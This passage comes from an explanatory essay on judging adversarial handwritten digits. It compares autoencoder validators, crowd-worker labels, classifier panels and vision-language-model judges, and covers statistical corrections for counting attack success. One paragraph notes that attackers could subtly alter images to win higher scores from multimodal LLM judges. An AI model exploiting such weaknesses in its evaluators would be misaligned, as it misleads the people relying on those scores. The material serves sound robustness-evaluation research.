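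It would be better to choose judges by how well they agree with people on the kind of image in question. Raw agreement can mislead, because two good readers will agree on most digits whatever their weaknesses. Error consistency, which *LAION-C* (2025) uses to compare vision models with people, corrects for this. It measures how often two readers are right or wrong on the same images, beyond what chance would produce:

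(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers are each right on 90% of images and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Error consistency measures agreement beyond this chance level. If the readers actually agree on 90%, their error consistency is 0.44, and a score of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same images. The vision models in *LAION-C* scored between 0.15 and 0.45 against people, so the models and people often failed on different images.

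A researcher who wants to use a panel on generated digits should therefore have people label a sample first, including some images on which the panel is unanimous. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends repeating this kind of calibration for each combination of judge and model, and the digit results support that advice. MT-A disagreed with the requested label on 2.6% of the images made to fool the simple network and 47.6% of those made to fool MT-C, so testing it on one set would have revealed little about its reliability on the other.

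## Can validity checks or vision-language models judge the images?

Most digit classifiers name a digit even for a scribble, so researchers also use other automatic checks on generated images. Validity checks look for images that aren't digits at all, and realism scores measure how natural an image looks. Vision-language models take a picture and a written question and answer in words, so they could do either job or simply name the digit. It is easy to treat a pass on one check as a pass on all of them, but they answer different questions. These are some images a generator might produce when asked for a 9:

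| Image | Is it a digit? | Does it look real? | Is it the requested digit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 9 in ordinary handwriting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A 4 in ordinary handwriting | Yes | Yes | No |
| A clear 9 covered in grey specks | Yes | No | Yes |
| A scribble that a pen could have left | No | Yes | No |

An image that shows the requested digit must show a digit, but that is the only fixed link between the columns. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, print three misclassified images that illustrate this. One is a recognisable 9, which is the expected label, one is a digit that no longer matches the expected label, and one isn't a digit.

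### How automated validators work

Many automated validators use an autoencoder to compress an image and rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on real digits tends to rebuild digits well and other images badly. The validator compares the original image x with the rebuilt image x̂, for example by averaging (x − x̂)² over the 784 pixels, and rejects the image if this reconstruction error is too large.

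Two well-known validators set the cut-off differently. SelfOracle, first built for self-driving cars, fits a statistical curve to the errors on the training images, and the user sets the cut-off by choosing what share of real digits it may wrongly reject. DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation) also needs a set of images that are not digits, such as pictures of clothes, and uses the cut-off that best separates them from the digits.

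The autoencoder check doesn't use the requested label. If the cut-off is an error of 0.03, a clean 4 drawn in place of a 9 might pass with an error of 0.01, because the autoencoder trained on thousands of 4s. A clear 9 on a grey background might fail with an error of 0.05, because the training digits all had black backgrounds.

One could instead train a separate autoencoder on each digit and see which one rebuilds the image best. This would give the image a label, but the autoencoders together would be another classifier, similar to the one Schott and colleagues built, and would need the same testing as any other method of judging the images.

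### Valid digits with the wrong label

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared both validators with people. They ran five test generators, programs that look for images a classifier gets wrong, on three tasks: handwritten digits, house numbers and photographs of objects. They hired 220 crowd workers, and two workers looked at each image and either chose a class or answered that the image didn't belong to the task. Overall, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people about validity 78% of the time.

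For MNIST, each generator produced 100 misclassified images that were supposed to show a 5. The table omits images if the two workers disagreed about their validity.

| Generator | What it changes | Valid according to people | Valid images that kept the label 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Adds noise to the pixels | 100% | 99% |
| DeepJanus | Moves points that define the strokes | 100% | 93% |
| DeepXplore | Changes the brightness or covers patches | 81% | 92% |
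| Sinvad | Alters the compressed code of an autoencoder | 100% | 58% |
| Feature Perturbations | Alters the internal activity of a GAN | 99% | 54% |

SelfOracle accepted every image from DeepJanus, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, so it couldn't distinguish the generator that nearly always preserved the 5 from the two that lost it almost half the time. This isn't surprising, because Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use networks trained to produce images like those in the dataset, and SelfOracle checks for that same resemblance.

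Some of the images that lost their label may be ambiguous rather than clear examples of another digit. If one worker answered 5 and the other answered 6, Riccio and Tonella counted them as agreeing that the image was valid. Two workers per image are too few to tell how many of these images were ambiguous.

The 78% agreement overstates how well the validators spotted invalid digits. On MNIST, the two workers agreed about the validity of 478 images and judged 19 of them invalid. Of those 19, 18 came from DeepXplore, which sometimes brightens or darkens an image until it is almost entirely white or black. Both validators accepted all 19, perhaps because a nearly blank image is easy to rebuild. A validator that accepted every image would have agreed with the workers on 96% of the 478, compared with 83% for SelfOracle and 67% for DAIV.

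DAIV also rejected many useful images. It rejected 59 of 99 valid images from DLFuzz, nearly all of which still showed a 5, but accepted 94 of 96 from Sinvad. Riccio and Tonella attribute such rejections to faint background noise, which people ignore but never appears in the training images. If accepted and rejected images within each generator's set kept their label equally often, filtering all five sets with DAIV would lower the share of images that show a 5 from about 76% to 69%.

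The other two tasks had similar problems. On average, only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. For photographs of objects, both validators accepted everything, including some Sinvad pictures that people said showed no real object. These pictures contained familiar small details, which the autoencoder could rebuild, but the details didn't form a recognizable object.

Riccio and Tonella suggest training validators on slightly noisy images and using human judgements to teach them what an image means. A newer validator, DeepNaqqal, is designed to match human judgements of generated images, but according to *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026), it predicts only whether an image is valid, not its correct label.

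### The same search with three generators

To find out which kind of generator is best for testing classifiers, Maryam and colleagues ran the same search with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a GAN and a diffusion model. Automated validators don't check the label, so the team had 364 crowd workers judge the images instead, again with two per image.

The search is evolutionary, like the one by Nesmachnow and Toutouh. It starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly and tries to lower the classifier's score for the expected digit relative to its highest score for any other digit. If a round brings no improvement, the size of the random changes doubles. The search stops at the first misclassified image or after 250 rounds.

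They tried 100 starting points for each generator. These are the MNIST results with the larger of two initial step sizes:

| Generator | Misclassified images | Valid according to people | Valid and still the expected digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| Diffusion model | 87 | 35 | 12 |

Of the 282 misclassified images, 175 were valid and 90 still showed the expected digit. A researcher who counted every misclassification as a success would report about three times as many successes as one who also checked the labels, and one who checked only validity would report nearly twice as many. The 90 may be slightly low, because an image didn't count as valid if the two workers disagreed about whether it was a digit.

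The confirmed share is 32%, compared with 87% to 89% in Song and colleagues' experiments on certified classifiers. The search is probably part of the reason. Song and colleagues penalised movement away from the starting point, whereas this search takes larger steps whenever it gets stuck, so it can keep going until the digit changes.

Smaller initial steps seemed to help on MNIST, but with them the VAE and the GAN together produced only 12 misclassified images, of which 8 were valid and 7 kept their label. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence across all their tasks that larger steps make the images less valid or less likely to keep their labels.

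The diffusion model's poor result may not be typical of diffusion models. Maryam and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion, which was originally trained on colour pictures, whereas Beerens and colleagues trained a model directly on MNIST-sized digits. Maryam and colleagues also lowered the setting that controls how closely the model follows its written prompt, from 3.5 for the starting images to 1.4 during the search, which may have made it easier for the digit to change. The same kind of model did much better on photographs of pizza. With the larger steps, all 73 misclassified pictures were valid and 63 still showed a pizza.

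### Valid images between two digits

Validity is an especially poor guide when a generator targets the boundary between two digits. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, Mimicry, that does this. It takes a generated digit, finds the classifier's second choice for it, and blends in features of that second digit until the classifier gives both digits about the same confidence.

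They showed ten of the resulting MNIST images to about 20 people, who could select every digit they recognised or answer "Not applicable". On average, 96.5% of the answers named at least one digit, 46.0% named the original digit and 42.2% named the digit that Mimicry had blended in. A perfect validity check would keep nearly all of these images, even though people recognised the original digit less than half the time. The averages could come from ten ambiguous digits, or from five clear originals and five clear examples of the other digit.

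Validity rates also vary between studies of the same generator. Riccio and Tonella reported that 100% of the MNIST images from both Sinvad and DeepJanus were valid, but when Weißl and colleagues tested these generators, people found only 79% and 83% valid, respectively. Weißl and colleagues covered all ten digits instead of only 5s, attacked a different classifier and let people select several answers. A generator's validity rate in one experiment therefore can't safely replace checking its images in another.

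### Whether an image looks real

In their SCOOTER experiments, Fazlija and colleagues tested the realism of photographs altered by six attacks. In total, 346 people each rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). For an attack to pass, the average ratings of its altered images and the real ones had to be statistically equivalent, within 0.2 points.

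All six attacks failed. Average scores across the experiments ranged from 0.59 to 1.03 for real photographs and from −1.69 to −0.52 for altered ones. Even the most convincing attack had a gap of 1.1 points, more than five times the allowed difference. The attacks had to fool a classifier trained to resist small pixel changes, so they may have needed more visible alterations than they would against an ordinary classifier.

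Automatic realism scores were a poor substitute for these ratings. Beerens and colleagues used the Fréchet distance, with a class-aware version for digits. The attack that scored best was the one people found least convincing, and it often recoloured whole pictures in unnatural ways.

Fazlija and colleagues also gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, instructions based on those for the human raters. It gave negative ratings to 89–95% of the altered images from four attacks, but to only 61% and 29% of those from the other two. People also found the attack with the 29% figure the most convincing, but on average they still rated its images as modified, while GPT-4o rated them as real. Using GPT-4o cost only about $1.66 per thousand images. Newer models may give quite different ratings.

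Song and colleagues tested the realism of adversarial images made from scratch by showing them side by side with real ones. People picked out the generated images 76.8% of the time and strongly perturbed images 92.9% of the time. The generated images were harder to spot than the perturbed ones but still noticeably different from real ones, since guessing would be right half the time.

Neither experiment determines what an image shows. A generator that drew natural-looking 4s when asked for 9s would pass any test of realism, and an obviously computer-generated 9 can still be easy to read. Realism matters mainly when an attacker needs to avoid suspicion, for example to get an altered picture past a moderator.

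### Asking a vision-language model for the digit

A researcher can ask a vision-language model which digit an image shows, with "no digit" and "could be more than one" among the possible answers. Unlike a reconstruction error, the response directly addresses the label. The model has also learned from far more than the 60,000 MNIST training images, so it may not share all the weaknesses of ordinary digit classifiers, though both could still tend to get the same images wrong.

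The model must first be able to read ordinary digits. *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) reports how well ten models do this. Its main experiment lets a model see only a small part of a digit at a time, but a control showed each model 100 complete MNIST images, ten of each digit.

| Model | Complete digits read correctly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98% |
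| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96% |
| Claude 5 Fable | 95% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 94% |
| Claude 5 Opus | 93% |
| GLM-4.6V | 91% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83% |

Most of these scores are surprisingly low. The small network that Beerens and colleagues attacked was right on 99.02% of real digits, and the majority votes of Song and colleagues' crowd workers were right on 99.6%. With 100 digits per model, a difference of a few points may be due to chance, but 83% and 88% are clearly worse than people. GPT-5.6 Sol improved to 92% with a larger reasoning budget. Newer models may do better, so it makes sense to test the exact model and settings on real digits before using the model as a judge.

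Image preparation could also affect the answers. Toh and colleagues inverted the digits to black on white, enlarged them from 28 to 224 pixels on each side, and turned every pixel fully black or fully white. Enlarging a tiny image is sensible, but removing the greys would be a mistake for adversarial digits, because the judge would be given a different image from the one that fooled the classifier. With their threshold, ink at roughly a fifth of full strength or more becomes solid black. If an attack closes the top of a 4 with a faint stroke at 40% strength, the stroke becomes solid and the image looks much more like a 9. Noise at 10% strength would disappear.

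The wording of the question matters for models as it does for people. In VLTest, Duan and colleagues use a vision-language model to check failures of other vision-language models on tasks that combine photographs and text. The judging model receives the original input and its correct answer. It first decides whether the altered input still has the same answer, without seeing the tested model's reply, and then decides whether that reply was wrong.

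Hiding the tested model's reply from the judge would be a good precaution for digits too. Giving the judge the correct answer is harder to do with digits, because a digit generated from scratch has no original with a known label. As with human judges, it would be safer to ask the model which digit it sees without revealing the requested label, then compare its answer with that label.

Duan and colleagues used human labels to check the failures their judge had confirmed, and 88.8% to 94.6% were correct. If the same rates held elsewhere, 54 to 112 of every 1,000 confirmed failures would be mistakes. That may be accurate enough for finding problems to investigate, but the mistakes would noticeably inflate a reported success rate unless the researcher corrected for them. These figures cover only the failures the judge confirmed, so a judge that rejected half of the genuine failures could have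 the same precision.

Adversarial images may also fool the judge. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) warns that attackers could subtly change images to get higher quality scores from such models. A digit made to fool a small MNIST classifier wasn't designed to fool the judge. It might still do so through transfer, as happened between digit classifiers, or the vision-language model might read it easily. Toh and colleagues used real digits and Duan and colleagues used photographs, so their results don't show which is more likely.

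The 7,700 or so adversarial digits that Song and colleagues' workers confirmed would be a good test of a vision-language model. If the model labeled nearly all of them as people did, transfer would be a minor concern for that kind of attack. The model should also label disputed digits, such as those in variMNIST, as a control.

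## How should success be counted when some labels stay in doubt?

To report a success rate, a researcher has to decide how to count images whose labels people dispute and what total to divide by. Either choice can change the rate by more than ten percentage points for the same set of images.

In an invented example, a researcher generates 1,000 digits, and the target classifier gives 936 of them a label other than the requested one, the same rate that Beerens and colleagues reported. People label a random 200 of the 936. They agree on the requested digit for 150 images, disagree on 30, and agree on some other digit for 20. We assume for now that the classifier chose the same digit as the people for each of those 20, so they are plain generator errors.

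### One batch, several rates

The 150 confirmed images are 75% of the labelled sample. If the same share holds for all 936 misclassified images, about 702 of the 1,000 generated digits are true adversarial examples, which gives a validated success rate of 70%.

The standard error of 0.75 from 200 images is √(0.75 × 0.25/200), or 0.031, so the 95% interval for the confirmed share runs from 69% to 81%. Multiplying by 0.936 gives roughly 65% to 76% for the validated success rate. Labelling 800 images instead of 200 would halve the width of this interval. Running the classifier on more digits would barely narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

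The researcher could truthfully report 94%, the share of images misclassified; 75%, the share of misclassified images that people confirmed; or 70%, the share of all images that were both misclassified and confirmed. If the researcher had searched from 4,000 starting points to find these 1,000 digits and discarded the failures, a fourth possible figure would be 18%, the share of attempts that produced a true adversarial example. The success rates that Song and colleagues report for certified classifiers are calculated like the 75% figure, as a share of misclassified images.

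Suppose that for 5 of the 20 images that show another digit, people see a 7 but the classifier answers 4. Counting these 5 as true adversarial examples raises the validated success rate to 73%. Leaving them out is also reasonable if the researcher reports doing so.

### Three policies for divided votes

The 30 disputed images make a bigger difference. The researcher can drop them, count them as failures, or give each one partial credit equal to its share of votes for the requested digit. The table uses an assumed average share of one half.

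| Policy for the 30 disputed images | Share of misclassified images | Share of all generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 88% | 82% |
| Count them as failures | 75% | 70% |
| Give partial credit | 83% | 77% |

The 82% is uncertain because it assumes that none of the 64 correctly classified images is ambiguous, and nobody has labelled those images. Any ambiguous ones would have to be dropped too if ambiguous digits are excluded from the whole batch.

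If disputed images are dropped, an attack can score well even when most of its images are disputed. For example, if people disagreed about 190 of the 200 labelled images and the other 10 were clear successes, the confirmed share would be 100%. This policy measures only how often the classifier is wrong when a misclassified image is legible.

Partial credit has a different weakness because it can give the same score to attacks with different results. An attack that makes 200 digits with evenly split votes scores 50%, and so does one that makes 100 clear successes and 100 clear failures, but only the second shows that the classifier misreads legible digits. Applied consistently, partial credit also lowers the score of a clear 9 whenever one worker presses the wrong button. The overall score is then the share of individual votes for the requested digit, which is what Dunn and colleagues reported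 for their generators.

Counting disputed images as failures best fits the definition of a true adversarial example, which requires a clear human reading. The main drawback is that careless votes lower the success rate. If 10 of the 30 disputed images divided people only because someone clicked the wrong button, the validated success rate should be 75% instead of 70%. Collecting more votes on the 30 images would find most of these cases with little effort. The researcher should also collect more votes on some of the 150, because people will have agreed on a few ambiguous digits by chance.

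Song and colleagues' majority vote is a lenient version of this policy, because an image passes on a 3–2 split. They also tried to avoid disputes by asking workers to label digits and the sex of faces, which they considered less ambiguous than photographs of clothes or the small pictures in CIFAR-10.

A later contest gave graded credit for image quality. The organisers ran each finalist's attack on 5,000 private photographs, according to *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021). Five people compared each misclassified picture with its original and voted on whether the meaning had changed. If the majority said it had, the picture scored zero. Otherwise, its score was its average quality rating divided by the maximum rating.

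The winning team scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000, or 44%, although its attack had fooled the target models on 83% of the images in the previous stage. The runner-up had the lowest misclassification rates of the top five in both earlier stages, and the organisers attribute its second place to the good visual quality of most of its images. The scoring rule therefore affected the ranking as well as the scores. But it would not have solved the problem of ambiguous digits, because an image still earned full credit for meaning on a 3–2 vote.

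### A contest limited to undisputed images

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest that would avoid almost all disputes. Defenders would submit classifiers that answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers could submit any image, and a single confident mistake on an unambiguous image would break the defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize pool.

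At least three raters would check each submitted image and answer whether it contained a bird or a depiction of one, and likewise for a bicycle. The answers would run from "definitely yes" to "definitely no", with two unsure answers in between. An image would count only if every rater answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The object would also have to fill at least half the image, be complete and unobstructed, and be real or a photorealistic rendering.

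This rule excludes many images that nobody would misread, such as a cartoon bird, a bicycle partly hidden by a lamp post, or a photograph of a bird perched on a bicycle. A classifier that labeled the cartoon bird a bicycle would have made an obvious mistake, but the contest wouldn't have counted it.

That loss matters little in a contest where one valid image is enough to win, because an attacker whose image failed could upload a similar one, up to ten a day. It matters much more when measuring a success rate. Under the same rule, the 30 disputed digits would fail, and so would many of the 150 confirmed ones. If each of three raters independently gave the required "definite" answers for 95% of clear digits, 14% of those digits would fail.

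The wording of the answers is worth copying, however. A rater who chose "definitely yes" also had to be confident that no other rater would guess "no". Suppose 52% of readers see a digit as a 9 and 45% see it as a 4. If three readers are asked only to name the digit, all three will agree about 23% of the time, and the image will look clear. With this wording, a reader who sees a 9 but notices that it could pass for a 4 should choose an unsure answer instead.

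Brown and colleagues planned several checks on the raters. Defenders could appeal, and a review board could overrule a decision if it publicly explained why. Before awarding the main prize, the board would re-examine every image the raters had rejected. The organisers would also publish the images with each rater's anonymous ID and answers.

The full contest appears never to have opened. The organisers first ran a warm-up with fixed attacks on a two-class version of MNIST and on images of birds and bicycles. The scoreboard on the contest's code page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato that scored 100% on every bird-or-bicycle test. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying this entry and preparing to launch the contest, according to the copy of their notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples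 Challenge*. A directory entry for *unrestricted adversarial examples*, updated in December 2025, dates the last code change to 17 September 2020. The rule was therefore apparently never tested against attackers with money at stake, who would have had good reason to look for images that only just satisfied three raters.

### Correcting a panel's verdict

Suppose the researcher uses the same generator to make a much larger batch, gets 10,000 misclassified images, and can't afford to have people label them. A panel of other classifiers returns the requested digit for 80% of them. This 80% isn't yet an estimate of the share that are true adversarial examples, because the panel makes mistakes in both directions.

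Let s be the share of true adversarial examples that the panel passes, and c the share of all other images that it rejects. If θ is the true share of adversarial examples in the batch, the panel will pass a share

q = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

The first term covers the images it passes correctly, and the second covers those it passes by mistake. Solving for θ gives

θ = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It was introduced in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for studies in which a language model grades answers, and the same algebra works for digits.

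With q = 0.80 and s = 0.93, the answer depends heavily on c:

| Share of other images that the panel rejects (c) | Estimated true share (θ) |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | 0 |

The raw pass rate of 80% is slightly too low if c is 0.80 and ten percentage points too high if c is 0.50. In the last row, the panel passes 80% of the images that aren't adversarial examples, so it would produce an 80% pass rate even if the batch contained no adversarial examples.

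Images that people have confirmed can be used to measure only s, so Song and colleagues' test of five classifiers on confirmed digits provides half of what the formula needs. To measure c, the researcher has to run the panel on images known not to be true adversarial examples.

Of the 200 labelled images from the first batch, 150 were confirmed, 20 clearly show another digit, and 30 divided people. Suppose the panel passes 139 of the confirmed images, which gives s = 0.93. Suppose it also rejects 19 of the 20 that show another digit but only 6 of the 30 that divided people. That makes 25 rejections out of 50, so c = 0.50 and the estimate for the new batch is 70%.

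A researcher who tested the panel only on clear wrong digits would have found c = 0.95 and estimated 85%. Testing it only on ambiguous digits would bias the estimate in the other direction. The test images therefore need the same mix of ambiguous digits, wrong digits and scribbles as the batch.

### Is the panel worth using?

The corrected estimate also inherits the uncertainty in s and c. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for it:

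[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here n is the number of images the panel judged, m₁ is the number of true adversarial examples used to measure s, and m₀ is the number of other images used to measure c. The example has n = 10,000, m₁ = 150 and m₀ = 50, which gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 82%.

The 200 human labels would have been more useful on random images from the new batch. If people had confirmed 70% of those images, the interval would have been 64% to 76%, with no panel at all. Even if c were 0.80, the corrected panel would do no better than direct labelling. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which it does better. If s and c are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where exactly half the images are genuine. None of the seven language models they tested on one set of human preferences met the condition,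 although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

The correction makes more sense if the researcher can reuse the same 200 labels for many batches, but this requires s and c to stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that the estimator still works if a new batch has a different share of true adversarial examples, as long as those error rates don't change. If another generator makes more ambiguous digits and fewer clearly wrong ones, c will probably fall even with the same panel.

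Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a grader's error rates can differ between the models it grades. He used language models to grade two other models' answers to exam questions. For one grader, s + c − 1 was 0.09 on one model's biology answers and 0.38 on the other's. When he applied a single pair of error rates to both models, one of the biology comparisons confidently favoured the wrong model. A small s + c − 1 also magnifies any error in the rates, because the formula divides by it. Dunn and colleagues' digit classifiers also varied a great deal from one set of generated images to another, so a researcher shouldn't borrow a panel's error rates from a different attack.

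If the human-labelled images are a random sample of the batch, the researcher can use the panel more safely. They start with the human estimate and adjust it by a fraction of the difference between the panel's pass rate on the whole batch and its pass rate on the labelled sample. Fiedler found that a method of this kind, PPI++, worked better with weak judges. With the invented panel, it would narrow the interval by at most about 13%, a modest gain that requires no extra human labels.

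*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example of how to report a correction. It uses an automated judge to decide whether pairs drawn from different reviewers are similar, and reports that the judge was correct on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 others. Readers can recompute the intervals from these counts, which they couldn't do from percentages alone. The paper also states that the labelled pairs all involved AI reviews, so applying these accuracy rates to pairs of human reviewers is an untested assumption.

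### The Dawid–Skene model

The Rogan–Gladen estimator needs some images with trusted labels. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, is designed to work without them by estimating the labels and the judges' errors together. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that the model gives each judge a full confusion matrix but does not measure how difficult each image is.

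For digits, the procedure usually starts by treating the majority vote as provisionally correct. It uses those labels to estimate each judge's confusion matrix, which records how often the judge calls a 9 a 4, a 4 a 9, and so on. It then recalculates the probability of each label for every image, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable, and uses the results to update the matrices. These two steps alternate until the results stop changing. This works well when judges make mistakes independently, because the procedure can detect that one of them often mistakes 7s for 1s and give those answers less weight.

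The Dawid–Skene model assumes that judges err independently once the true label is fixed. Suppose three classifiers each read 4s and 9s correctly 90% of the time, the two digits are equally common, and all three call an image a 4. If their errors are independent, the odds that it is a 4 are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. If they always make the same mistakes, the second and third answers add nothing and the odds are only 9 to 1. In that case the model would still give a 99.9% probability that the image is a 4, when the correct figure is 90%. Worse, if a fourth classifier correctly labeled 9s that the other three had called 4s, the model could rate the fourth as unreliable.

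In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the majority vote of nine language models was right on 72% of the items in one dataset. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when they had access to the correct answers. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

Mixing different kinds of judge may not fix this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different type of automated judge made correlated errors, but couldn't determine which of several possible causes explained them.

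Even when the judges are independent people, the model handles ambiguous digits badly, because it is designed to correct for unreliable readers and assumes that every image has one true label. Suppose 52 readers call an image a 9 and 45 call it a 4, and the model has estimated that readers get both digits right 90% of the time. The seven extra votes make the odds 9⁷ to one, or almost five million to one, that the image is a 9, so the model would record one of the most disputed digits in the set as a near-certain 9.

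### What to report

A reader who wants to apply a different policy needs the data behind the rate:

- The requested label, the classifier's label and the human labels for each image. The human labels should include every individual vote, "no digit" answers and an anonymous ID for each worker, as Brown and colleagues planned. With all three labels, anyone can separate a misread 9 from a correctly read 4.
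- The voting rule, chosen before anyone sees the results, and the numbers of confirmed, disputed and wrong-digit images. "150, 30 and 20" is more useful than any single percentage, because readers can work out all the rates in the table above from it and the misclassification rate.
- Results for a control generator, trained in the same way but without the attack. The clean model that Beerens and colleagues trained is a good example, though they collected no human labels for it. If people confirm only 90% of a control generator's digits, a confirmed share of 75% for the attack looks less bad. The control also shows how many mistakes the classifier makes without any attack. Fazlija and colleagues want the target to classify their unaltered photographs easily for a similar reason, so that attackers don't get some successes "for free".
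- The number of attempts, including failed searches, and how many human-labelled images of each kind were used to test any panel.
- A random sample for human labelling, not a selection of the clearest or most striking images. A sample of 200 is enough for the overall rate but contains only about 20 images of each digit, so a 75% confirmed share for 9s alone would be uncertain by about 19 points either way. Someone who mainly wants to know about 4s and 9s should sample those digits more heavily and weight the results when calculating the overall rate.
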